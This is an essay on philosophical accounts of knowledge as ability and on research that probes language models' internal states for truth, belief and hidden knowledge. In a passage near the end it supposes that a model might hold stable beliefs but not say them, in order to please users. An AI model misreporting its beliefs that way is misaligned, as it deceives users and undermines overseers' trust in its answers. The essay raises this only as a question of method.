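Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that the grammar of "knows" is closely related to that of "can" and "is able to", and also to that of "understands". Hasok Chang, who quotes him in *Active Knowledge*, adds that the English words "know" and "can" come from the same root. Wittgenstein was comparing how we use words, not defining knowledge, but the comparison fits much of what we say. If you claim to know the way to the station, we expect you to be able to get there or direct someone else. You still know the way when you are asleep, just as you still have the ability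 to swim.

Anthony Kenny defined knowing as the ability to modify your behaviour in pursuit of your goals, in ways nobody could list in advance. If you know that a shop closes at five, you might hurry, phone ahead, or stay at home, depending on what you want.

Robert Stalnaker takes knowing to be possessing information together with the capacity to act on it. He thinks of information as ruling out possibilities. When you learn that the shop closes at five, you rule out every way the world could be in which it closes at six. The capacity to act matters because information in this sense is too easy to have. The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win from the starting position, so anyone who knows the rules has in a sense ruled out the wrong answer. Yet nobody knows the right one, because nobody can work it out and play accordingly. The capacity can also vary with the task. A touch-typist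 can hit the letter "v" without looking, but may be unable to tell you which letters are next to it. (L. A. Paul has since applied Stalnaker's idea to machines.)

In *Knowledge as Potential for Action*, Hetherington (2017) makes the stronger claim that knowing a fact is nothing more than having a bundle of abilities. When someone asks you what 58 + 68 is, you calculate, accept the result and say "126". If you look inside yourself for a lasting belief that the sum is 126, you will notice only acts like these, much as David Hume looked for his self and found only particular perceptions. Hetherington suggests that your knowledge is simply the ability to do such things, and you can have that ability without using it. Suppose you look at a barn and never think about its red roof. You still know that the roof is red if you could picture the colour or name it when asked.

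Many people will think this is backwards, and that you can answer "126" because you know the sum is 126. Hetherington replies with an argument from Gilbert Ryle. If every intelligent act needed guidance from a separate piece of knowledge, applying that knowledge would also be an intelligent act, so it would need guidance from another piece, and so on without end.

Hetherington assumes that Ryle was right only for the sake of argument. An opponent can say that people often apply what they know automatically, without needing more knowledge to do it. Even if Ryle was right, his argument shows only that *some* intelligent acts have no knowledge of facts behind them, not that saying "126" is one of them. It also doesn't help Hetherington much that we can't find a lasting belief by looking inward, because we can't find a lasting ability that way either. Hetherington admits this, but thinks it matters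 less because nobody expects to find an ability by looking inward.

Hetherington's account does help explain the case of Kate, who correctly writes 1603 in her exam while thinking she is guessing. He agrees with the people who said that she knows the date but doesn't believe it. Without the belief, she can do less with her knowledge. She would qualify the answer if she could, and might leave it blank if the exam didn't force her to write something. So for Hetherington, knowledge doesn't require belief, but belief can make it stronger. He doesn't say how many of these abilities a person needs in order to know something.

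Chang objects to traditional accounts for a different reason. They treat knowledge as the possession of true propositions, but much of what scientists know is how to do things, such as sequencing DNA or making new chemical elements. He calls this "active knowledge". Unlike Hetherington, he doesn't claim that knowing a fact is just a bundle of abilities. He thinks that people need abilities to know facts, since they have to be able to use a language, and that the point of having a true proposition is what it helps them do.

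Chang also denies that success is enough for active knowledge. People sometimes succeed by luck, and even reliable success may not involve knowledge. He quotes Paul Snowdon's observation that nobody would say you know how to digest a three-course meal, although you can do it. Chang says active knowledge also requires some understanding, which he describes as coordinating what you do toward an aim. This seems right, but it complicates the account. You can't coordinate your actions toward an aim without being sensitive to how things are, and we hoped to explain that sensitivity by talking about action.

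### Attributing knowledge from the outside

Chang allows that understanding may be something we attribute to others. Two well-known proposals from outside traditional epistemology make attribution central and give rules for it.

Engineers describe a computer at several levels, including its circuits and its program. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed another level above the program. At this level, an agent has only goals, knowledge and a set of actions it can perform. It follows what Newell calls the principle of rationality, which means that it selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Its knowledge is whatever we have to attribute to it to work out its behaviour from this principle.

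Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office. The north corridor takes one minute and the south corridor takes three. The robot has two goals, to deliver the parcel and to do so as quickly as it can. This morning there is a ladder across the north corridor, and the robot takes the south corridor.

If it doesn't know about the ladder, then as far as it knows, both routes achieve the first goal and only north achieves the second. Newell adds a rule that an agent prefers actions that serve both goals, so it takes whatever the two sets of actions have in common:

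{north, south} ∩ {north} = {north}

We would therefore predict that it goes north. If it does know about the ladder, we would predict that it goes south, because only south leads to the parcel's destination. It went south, so we attribute to it the knowledge that the north corridor is blocked.

One trip isn't much evidence. The robot may go south every morning, or its designers may have given it a third goal, such as staying on carpet. We can test these explanations by changing the situation. If it goes north after passing the corridor and seeing that someone has moved the ladder, it doesn't just have a habit of going south. If we send it to a room beyond the ladder in the north corridor and it takes the back stairs, it can use the same fact for a different purpose. Each new case makes it harder to explain the robot's behaviour without saying that it has picked up where the ladder is.

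In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance and compares it with two others. From the physical stance, you predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will work as its makers intended, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

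Dennett's main rule is to attribute to a system belief in all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. The robot's camera has faced the ladder and the ladder affects its deliveries, so we attribute a belief that the ladder is there, but probably none about the ladder's colour. To attribute a false belief, we need a special explanation of how the system came to hold it, such as a misleading sign that someone put up. We do much the same with a chess program when we say it won't take our knight because it knows it would lose its rook.

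The strategy also works to some extent on thermostats, clams and even lightning, which an electrician told Dennett "always wants to find the best way to ground". Dennett counts a system as a believer only if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in great variety, and a thermostat does little that the strategy could predict. This standard addresses the worry that belief depends only on the observer, which the strategy's wide reach may raise. *The intentional stance* raises the further worry that Martians might predict everything humans do from physics alone, without thinking of us as believers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss real patterns in what we do, which only someone who takes the intentional stance can describe.

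Newell also thinks the knowledge level is real, but he denies that any physical structure in the agent *is* its knowledge. In a single chess position, a good player could use facts about whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were ever taken. Newell thinks there is no end to such facts, so no finite structure could contain them all. One can object that the player is finite too. He answers that observers who don't know how the player works can't set a limit in advance. That is true of the observers, but it doesn't show that what the player knows has no limit.

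A related problem is that, on Newell's account, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so an agent that knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win. Newell says that the knowledge level is only an approximation, and a bad one for predicting what someone will make of new mathematical axioms in a short time. Dennett similarly starts with perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". These are sensible ways to make predictions, but we should be able to tell from a definition of knowledge when the approximation is right about what an agent knows. That depends on what the agent can actually work out.

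An agent's knowledge doesn't always determine what it does. Newell recalls a story in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he will have to marry. The princess knows which is which, but she is torn between letting him die and losing him to a rival. We can't predict her choice, however much we learn about what she knows. We also can't tell from the door she points to whether she knows where the tiger is.

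Finally, neither proposal makes knowledge factive. If someone moves the ladder while the robot is elsewhere, the robot will keep avoiding the north corridor. By Newell's definition, it still has the "knowledge" that the corridor is blocked, even though the corridor is now clear. So to decide what a system knows using either proposal, we also have to check whether the information guiding its actions is true.

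### Knowledge as prediction

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies programs that learn by trial and error, have tried to make the link with the world part of knowledge itself. In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, mostly finished around 2013, Ring (2021) proposes the "predictive knowledge hypothesis". It holds that everything an agent knows reduces to predictions about what it would sense if it acted in various ways. On this view, knowing that your keys are in your pocket means predicting that you will feel them if you put your hand there.

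Ring calls these predictions forecasts. A forecast concerns a way of behaving, π, and a rule for when to stop, β. If the agent starts in situation *s* and stops at step *k*, the forecast's value is the expected total

f(s) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c₍ₖ₋₁₎ + zₖ | π, β, s₀ = s],

where each *c* is an amount counted along the way and *z* is an amount added at the end. To forecast how many steps away a wall is, the agent counts 1 for each step forward and adds nothing at the end, so four steps from the wall the right value is 4. To forecast whether a basketball shot will go in, it counts nothing along the way and adds 1 at the end if the ball goes through the net, or 0 if it doesn't. The expected total is then the probability of scoring.

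The agent can improve its forecasts without anyone telling it the right answer. Suppose the robot estimates that it is six steps from the wall. It takes a step, looks again, and estimates that it has four to go. The new estimate implies a total of 1 + 4 = 5 steps, so the robot lowers its first estimate from six toward five.

Forecasts can also be about other forecasts. In a thought experiment, Ring describes an agent whose knowledge has twelve layers. The lowest consists only of pixels, touch and force sensors, and a few actions. The agent builds the layers above it from forecasts, and the highest correspond roughly to rooms and floor plans. This shows how a machine could connect a word like "doorway" to its own experience, without relying on people to interpret its symbols. But Ring chose all the forecasts by hand, and he says it is still an open question how an agent could decide which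 predictions are worth making.

He also leaves open whether forecasts could cover mathematical and historical facts, saying only that it is "not inconceivable". History seems especially difficult. Knowing that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 would have to consist in predicting, for example, that you will see "1603" if you look her up. But if every surviving record were forged to say 1603 and that date were wrong, these predictions would still come true, and you wouldn't know when she died. The keys raise a smaller version of this problem, because a stranger's keys might feel the same, but you can at least try them in your door.

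An accurate prediction isn't necessarily knowledge, since someone can predict a coin toss by luck. Kearney (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge*, complains that researchers in this area have said too little about what makes a prediction knowledge. *Making Meaning* (2019) argues that the approach doesn't yet reach the threshold for meaning required by its own project of having machines construct categories to describe their environment.

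### Go-karts and a sunken map

Newell and Ring both begin with an agent, but Alex Flint wanted to begin with physics. Flint asked how we could check a claim that knowledge is accumulating in part of a physical system. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) considers the answer that knowledge is whatever produces effective action toward a goal.

He starts with a computer that is looking for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it only once. At first the computer might find the satellite wherever it is. As it collects signals, it settles on one position, and it will fail badly if the satellite is somewhere else. So learning has made its success depend more on how the world is. This is surprising because we usually think knowledge makes us more flexible.

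Flint's test for this is to let an agent spend time in one environment, suddenly move it to another, and compare how well it does there with how well it would have done had it started there. The shortfall, averaged over many similar environments, measures how much the agent had learned about the first environment.

Suppose one go-kart uses a camera to plan for the next turn. If we replace a right turn with a left one just as the kart reaches it, the kart will take the turn badly because it has already begun to turn right. A second kart drives straight until it hits a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. The swap makes no difference to it, so it scores zero. A third kart drives the same way as the second but records everything its sensors detect on a hard drive. It contains more information about the track than the first kart does, but it also scores zero. Flint thinks this is the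 right result, because the third kart isn't ready to act on the information it has.

The test doesn't always distinguish knowledge from other lasting effects of experience. A kart with no camera might have a rusty steering column that tends to stick in the direction it last turned. After a series of right turns, it will handle a left turn worse than if it had been turning left all along. It would get a positive score, but calling the effect of the rust knowledge of the track seems too generous. The test also doesn't measure whether an agent is right. A kart that plans for a right turn when the track goes left has committed itself just as firmly as one that plans correctly, and Flint accepts that the commitment has to match the world.

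Flint gives a counterexample to his own test. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map or sees a copy. No action ever depends on the map, so by his test there is no knowledge on board. Yet anyone who had visited the ship would have seen the map taking shape, and Flint finds it strange to deny that it is knowledge just because nobody used it later.

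Charlie Steiner replied that we call the map knowledge because we expect people who can read maps to be around. Another commenter argued that *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* treats the map and the hard drive inconsistently. We could recover the hard drive and find accurate recordings on it, just as we could visit the ship and find an accurate map. Both should count as knowledge if we are asking what information they contain, and neither should if we are asking what some agent is using. The commenter saw the real difference as the work required, since getting the shape of the track out of raw recordings is harder than reading a coastline off a map.

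A third commenter suggested saying *whom* the knowledge is accessible to. The map contains knowledge of the coast for a helmsman to the extent that he can let the coast's shape affect his steering by looking at the map instead of the coast. He is using this knowledge if changing the map would change how he steers, and if he would reach his destination on time in fewer circumstances without it. Seeing the coast should help him little if he has the map, but a lot if he doesn't. On this view, 10,000 hours of video taken from ships would also contain knowledge of the coast for him, but less of it, because he would have to watch the video first. The commenter didn't know what to say about a helmsman who is sailing somewhere else and has no use for the map.

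An economic model described by the commenter johnswentworth helps with that problem. In it, a medieval smith can plan a different action for every way the world could be, except that he must do the same thing in any two cases he can't tell apart. If he can't distinguish two kinds of iron, he has to treat them alike. A note that reads differently for each kind lets him treat them differently. The note changes what he *can* do, even if he never makes a plough. Likewise, the helmsman could steer by the map if he wanted to go there.

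The sunken map is then less of a problem for anyone who ties knowledge to ability. Before the ship sank, the mapmaker could have warned the captain about a reef or chosen a safe place to land. He knew where the reef was because he could have done these things, even though he drowned before doing either. Like the unread books in Popper's library, the map could help someone gain knowledge, but its existence doesn't mean that anyone still knows the coast.

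### What acting can establish

As the mapmaker shows, what an agent knows need not affect anything it actually does. It is harder to describe someone who knows a fact but lacks even the capacity to use it. A completely paralysed woman may hear rain on the roof and know that it is raining, though she can't fetch an umbrella or speak. But she can still conclude that the garden will be wet, and Hetherington counts such acts of thought as actions. If she couldn't use the fact even in thought, and would be no more surprised to learn that the day had been dry, it is hard to see in what sense she would know it. So some capacity to use a fact seems necessary for knowing it, but only if thinking counts as using it. That is a much weaker requirement than guiding behaviour, and Williamson could accept it while saying that the capacity comes from a state of mind.

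This capacity isn't sufficient for knowledge. It doesn't guarantee truth, as the robot that avoids an empty corridor shows, and even a robot that is right may be right by luck. Suppose the robot's sensor is stuck on "blocked" on a morning when the corridor happens to be blocked. It takes the right route without knowing that the route is right. We could exclude this case by requiring that the robot be able to adjust its route to whether the corridor is blocked, which it can't do with a stuck sensor. But suppose the robot has a good camera and sees a life-size poster of a ladder, with a real ladder hidden behind it. This robot can normally tell a blocked corridor from a clear one, but this time it is right only by luck, like James with his robot dog.

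The natural response is to require that the robot be right *because* of its ability. Ernest Sosa, whom Chang discusses, similarly evaluates actions by asking whether they succeed because the agent is competent. This requirement seems to give the right answer about the poster. But we now need to know when success is due to ability rather than luck, which is close to what philosophers were trying to work out when they added conditions to justified true belief.

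What a system does is still some of the best evidence of what it knows, especially when it uses the same fact for several different goals. The burglar who searches all night gives us some reason to think he knew about the diamond. A commenter on Flint's post asks how we could find out what a robot vacuum cleaner believes if we don't trust it to answer truthfully. Watching it won't always help, because we may be wrong about its goals. If a chess program trying to lose left its rook where you could take it, you would probably conclude that it hadn't noticed the threat.

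## Looking for knowledge inside a language model

You can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model offered the same choice can't collect the dollar, and there is no obvious reason to think it would care about the money if it could. Behaviour is hard to interpret when we don't know what a system is trying to do, and it isn't clear that a language model is trying to do anything. But researchers can read every number a model computes, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that we should therefore look for a model's beliefs inside it.

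Most of this research looks for signs that a model represents a sentence as true. Representing a sentence as true would be closer to believing it than to knowing it, but if people generally believe what they know, belief is a sensible place to start.

### How a truth probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal state. To make one that detects truth, they typically do the following:

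1. Collect sentences whose truth or falsity nobody disputes, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and label each one true or false.
2. Run each sentence through the model and save part of its internal state, *h*, often the list of numbers for the last token at one layer.
3. Find a list of weights, *w*, and a number, *b*, that bring σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) as close as possible to 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones.
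4. Test the probe on sentences they didn't use in step 3.

Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight and adding the results, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe doesn't change the language model. If we picture each internal state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, *w* is a direction in that space, and the probe measures how far along it a point lies. The probe never receives the sentence, so using one is a bit like trying to tell from a brain scan whether someone believes what she is reading.

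Researchers often score probes by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher number than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

If a probe does well on new sentences, the model's internal state contains information that separates the true ones from the false ones, but the probe may not have found a representation of truth. Researchers have to train it on settled facts, which are also easy to verify online and accepted by most scientists. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the probe could be detecting one of these properties instead of truth, and testing it on more settled facts wouldn't reveal the mistake.

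It also doesn't follow that the model uses the information. Snow carries information about the shoe size of anyone who walks across it, but nothing in the snow depends on that information. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) discusses a test of whether a model uses such information. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, they could read from its internal state whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. This didn't show that the model kept track of the board, because the probes might have learned enough about Othello to work out the board from a record of the moves. So Li and colleagues edited the numbers that the probes relied on, as if a piece had changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed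 to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that it had been using those numbers to keep track of the game.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. If a model has beliefs, true ones should help explain why it performs its tasks so well, so the probe's readings should mostly be right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that seemed to pass this test, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about chance, even after they trained the probes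 on some other negated sentences.

Coherence requires that the readings fit together. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same truth value as "The dog is to the left of the cup." Burns and colleagues (2022) used a version of this condition to find truth without any labels, by looking for a reading that came out opposite for a sentence and its negation. This works even when nobody knows which of the two is true, as with "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and its negation. Yet Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes also became unreliable when sentences were rephrased using negation. A probe that did pass might still be tracking something other than truth, such as whether most Westerners believe the sentence, because that property is roughly coherent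 too.

Uniformity means that the same way of reading truth should work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found cases where it doesn't. The direction that separated true from false among positive statements about cities seemed to differ from the one that worked for negative statements.

The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the state when determining its output. Suppose you ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. If you then push its state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, it should recommend something else, perhaps the newspaper.

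One failure of this condition comes from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from some premises in 1,200 cases, exactly half of them valid. The model answered "YES" every time. But a probe on its internal state separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, even for forms of argument new to the probe. Whatever the probe detected did not affect the model's answers.

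Uniformity seems less important to believing than the other conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include it partly because a uniform state is easier for us to read, and that a model could track the truth piecemeal. If we discovered that people's brains store beliefs about plants differently from beliefs about numbers, we wouldn't conclude that people lack beliefs about either.

They also considered requiring reasonable readings instead of accurate ones. A model trained entirely on misleading text might have beliefs that were false but reasonable given that text. They chose accuracy mainly because it is easier to test. Either way, the four conditions are about belief. A state could meet them all and still represent some falsehoods as true, so meeting them is not enough for knowledge.

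### Answers a model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues do use the word "knowledge" for what they measure. Their *Inside-Out* defines it by comparing answers. Take a question and a set of plausible answers, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. Give each answer a score based on information from the model. The degree to which the model knows the fact is then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs),

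averaged over different wordings of the question. If K = 1, the model knows the fact perfectly. K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while internal scores can use anything it computes along the way. If an internal score gives a higher K than every external one, by more than chance would explain, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

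One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. They show two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. For the model Gemma 2 9B, the scores ranked this many pairs correctly:

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 |
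| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the internal state | 8 of 8 |

By this definition, the model knows who makes the bus, although it would most likely have answered "BMW".

Gekhman and colleagues did the same for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. Another language model marked the answers. They trained the probes on separate questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly, so that a probe would learn to recognise facts the model already had. The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question.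 K was 40 per cent higher on average, but 57 per cent higher for Gemma and only 14 per cent higher for Llama.

In about 7 per cent of cases, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue. The missing answers also limited how much the probe could improve accuracy. The models' usual answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest of the 1,000 raised this to 23.7 per cent, and it would have reached 32 per cent if the correct answer had always been among them.

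The comparison with a word on the tip of your tongue is imperfect, because someone in that state can usually recognise the word when she hears it. Here, a probe trained on about 2,000 other questions identifies the correct answer. The model itself does worse when researchers ask it whether the answer is correct. If knowing a fact involves being able to use it, the model seems to lack that ability until somebody attaches a probe.

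Ranking an answer highest is also weaker than believing it. In the bus example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. These scores are supposed to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, so even the top-ranked answer was slightly more likely to be wrong than right by the probe's estimate. Similarly, a detective may think the butler is the most likely of ten suspects without believing that he did it, let alone knowing it.

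An advantage of Gekhman and colleagues' definition is that recognising an answer as wrong isn't enough to count as knowledge. You can be sure that Napoleon didn't make the bus without having any idea who did. But the definition doesn't require the model to know related facts, such as that Paris is in France, which they say might also be necessary for knowing that Paris is its capital. In practice, they tested only one wording of each question.

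### What later studies found

The most direct support comes from newer and much larger models. Without using probes, Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 store nearly all the tested facts but often fail to recall them. The failures were concentrated among rare facts and questions that reversed the order in which a source stated the fact, and models recalled more when they could generate reasoning before answering. So the gap between what a model stores and what it outputs isn't only an effect of probing or a weakness of small models.

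Villuri and colleagues think that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge can be found in a model's output scores, without a probe. They went back to the small model that always answered "YES" and looked at its margin, its score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". The margin was always positive, but it was usually larger when the conclusion was valid, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. When they required a larger margin before counting an answer as "YES", accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for this model and only 0.008 for one with eight billion parameters.

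This shows that a model's probabilities can contain information that is missing from its text. It doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they had already compared their probe with the probability of "True", and changing the threshold for saying "True" doesn't change which of two answers has the higher probability. Villuri and colleagues also used artificial logic and maze problems, which may not be good evidence about recalling who wrote a book.

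Their other findings give more reason to doubt probes. When models had to write a conclusion themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the internal state did, because these models mostly failed by writing fragments. Even in the yes-or-no task, a probe got an AUC of 0.817 when the model received the conclusion without the premises, compared with 0.962 when it received both. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion was, not from whether it followed. When the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones in different roles, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The internal state therefore also reflected something about the argument, but the overall score alone would lead you to overestimate how much.

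A probe might also be detecting how hard a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using one model's internal state to predict whether a different model would answer a question correctly. For mathematics this worked as well as using the answering model's own state, and for factual questions it worked about as well for two of the three main models. These results could arise even if each model had private information, because the models were right and wrong about the same questions 75 to 80 per cent of the time. The paper therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own state was a better guide for factual questions, by about 5 per cent, but still had no advantage for mathematics. It seems that some information about a model's memory can be found only in that model, though less than the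 early results suggested.

Perhaps the biggest problem is that a model may be in much the same state when it recalls a fact as when it makes a mistake based on a common association. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares errors like this with errors about people the model has little information on, where it produces some plausible city.

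To tell the two kinds apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the model's prediction more than it typically did for correct answers, they concluded that the mistake came from something the model associated with the name. For a version of Llama 3, they found 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others. Existing methods for detecting errors, including ones that read the internal state, separated the other errors from correct answers with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors like the one about Obama, the AUCs were 0.48 to 0.69, the lowest being no better than guessing. Some similarity between these errors and correct answers is unsurprising, since the errors were sorted by their reliance on the name, but the researchers found further similarities when they interfered with other parts of the process.

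They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) supports this, finding that models make more confident errors as misleading correlations get stronger, and that probes fail to identify these errors. This fits Williamson's view of memory, since someone who only seems to remember something might look the same in a brain scan as someone who really remembers it.

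These studies mostly examine what is in a model now. *LUMOS* (2026) objects that researchers who test a model's knowledge, through its outputs or its internal states, rarely check what it saw in training. Without checking, they can't easily tell whether the model has retained a fact from a reliable source or made a good guess. If Albert had never learned any history, we would be much less inclined to say that he knew when Elizabeth died.

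### Representing without believing

Suppose better probes find accurate, coherent and uniform states that affect a model's outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein think the model could still lack beliefs, because believing something involves both representing it and being disposed to act on it.

Goldstein and Levinstein are fairly confident that language models have internal representations of the world. Philosophers disagree about what makes one thing represent another, so they go through the main theories and argue that language models meet the conditions of each. Models' internal states carry information about the world and affect what the models output, as in the Othello experiment. The structure of these states can also mirror what they represent. For example, researchers could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal states of Llama 2, although it had learned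 only from text. Other theories require a representation to come from something like natural selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein think training is similar enough, because it keeps the changes that improve a model's predictions.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help in predicting the next line of a physics textbook. This is their reply to the common objection that a program trained only to predict the next word has no reason to represent anything but words. Herrmann and Levinstein add that evolution favoured humans for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, yet we ended up with many true beliefs.

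Some of the evidence is unfavourable. Some researchers think the Othello model chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules, along with its representation of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein take results like this to suggest that models' representations are complicated and depend heavily on context. They may be right, but the more a representation depends on context, the less it resembles a belief, which you can normally use in many contexts.

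They are less sure about acting. On Robert Stalnaker's account of belief, to believe that it's raining is to be disposed to do things that would satisfy your desires if it were raining and your other beliefs were true. If so, nothing can have beliefs without having desires. Being able to act only by outputting text doesn't seem to rule out having either. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that we wouldn't deny beliefs to a person who could only communicate by text. Companies have also connected models to robot arms. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, make plans, test their work and try something else when it fails. It is natural to say that an agent reran a test because it believed it had fixed the bug.

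Goldstein and Levinstein mention several reasons to resist this description. Two are that an agent's goals come from its user and that it often starts each session with no memory of the last one. Neither seems decisive, since employees pursue goals their managers give them and people with severe amnesia still have beliefs. The more serious worry, as they say, is that a small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently. If a model acts as though a bridge is open when you ask one way and closed when you ask another, no single belief about the bridge explains what it does.

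One reply is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, but doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply could protect almost any claim about what a model believes from counterevidence, since you can dismiss every answer that doesn't fit as a lie. You would need other evidence of the belief, such as a probe reading that stays the same while the answers change. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is open, which seems fair.

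In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal for this research, which is to explain what AI systems do in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot outside, or thinking it fairly likely that it is hot outside. The central challenge, which he calls "thought logging", is to build something that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

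A truth probe does only a small part of this, because a researcher has to choose the sentence and the probe measures at most one attitude. Producing a thought log would require identifying which propositions the system is dealing with, and distinguishing believing one from wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. Goldstein and Levinstein describe some tools that may help. Sparse autoencoders break an internal state down into simpler features without needing labelled examples, and people can interpret many of these features. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal state. But an active feature for Paris shows only that Paris is involved, not what the model takes to be true of it.

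Suppose someone overcomes these difficulties and builds a log with entries like "believes that Paris is the capital of France". Could they ever correctly write "knows" instead of "believes" just from looking at the model?

### The mayor who resigned

Imagine that Ruth Okafor is the mayor of Larkfield. Last spring a company trained a language model on text that included many reports about her, and has not changed the model since. On Monday somebody asks the model who the mayor of Larkfield is, and it correctly outputs "Ruth Okafor". She resigns that night. On Tuesday somebody asks the same question and gets the same answer, which is now false.

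Assume that the model can't search the web and doesn't receive the date, and that the company runs it in exactly the same way on both days. Then its internal state, *h*, is the same on both days, so the probe's reading must be too:

σ(*w*·*h*(Monday) + *b*) = σ(*w*·*h*(Tuesday) + *b*)

If the probe's reading is 0.97 on Monday, it is 0.97 on Tuesday. But the model can't know on Tuesday that Okafor is the mayor, because she isn't. So if it knew this on Monday, the probe has failed to detect the change from knowing to not knowing. A better probe or a complete thought log wouldn't help, because any method that examines only the internal state has the same information on both days.

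The two answers arguably make different claims, since one is about who is mayor on Monday and the other about who is mayor on Tuesday. We can avoid this problem by comparing the actual Monday with the same Monday if Okafor had resigned at breakfast. The claim and the internal state are the same in both cases, but the claim is true in only one.

So a probe alone can't establish that the model knows who the mayor is, but philosophers disagree about what it misses. On the traditional view, it misses a fact about Larkfield. Williamson holds that knowing is a state of mind, so if the model knew on Monday, its state of mind changed overnight even though none of its numbers did. Strange as this sounds, he says much the same about the citizen who hadn't yet heard that Lincoln was dead.

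It isn't obvious that the model knew even on Monday. Someone living in Larkfield would probably have heard if Okafor had resigned the week before, so hearing nothing gives her some evidence that Okafor is still in office. The model, however, would have output the same name whatever had happened since the spring. If one mayor in a hundred left office each month, about 11 per cent of the model's answers about mayors would be wrong a year after training (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11), but the probe's readings would be as high as ever. If Okafor had spent the weekend deciding whether to resign, the model could easily have been wrong on Monday, so by Williamson's safety requirement it didn't know on either day.

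A probe might still establish that the model is in a belief-like state. Researchers would first check that the probe is accurate about many other officeholders, that it gives a low reading for "Ruth Okafor is not the mayor of Larkfield", and that the same direction works for other subjects. Then they could edit the state and see whether the model stops addressing letters to Mayor Okafor. None of these checks requires her to still be mayor, so a probe could pass them even if the model's answer on Tuesday is false. No probe has yet passed all of them convincingly.

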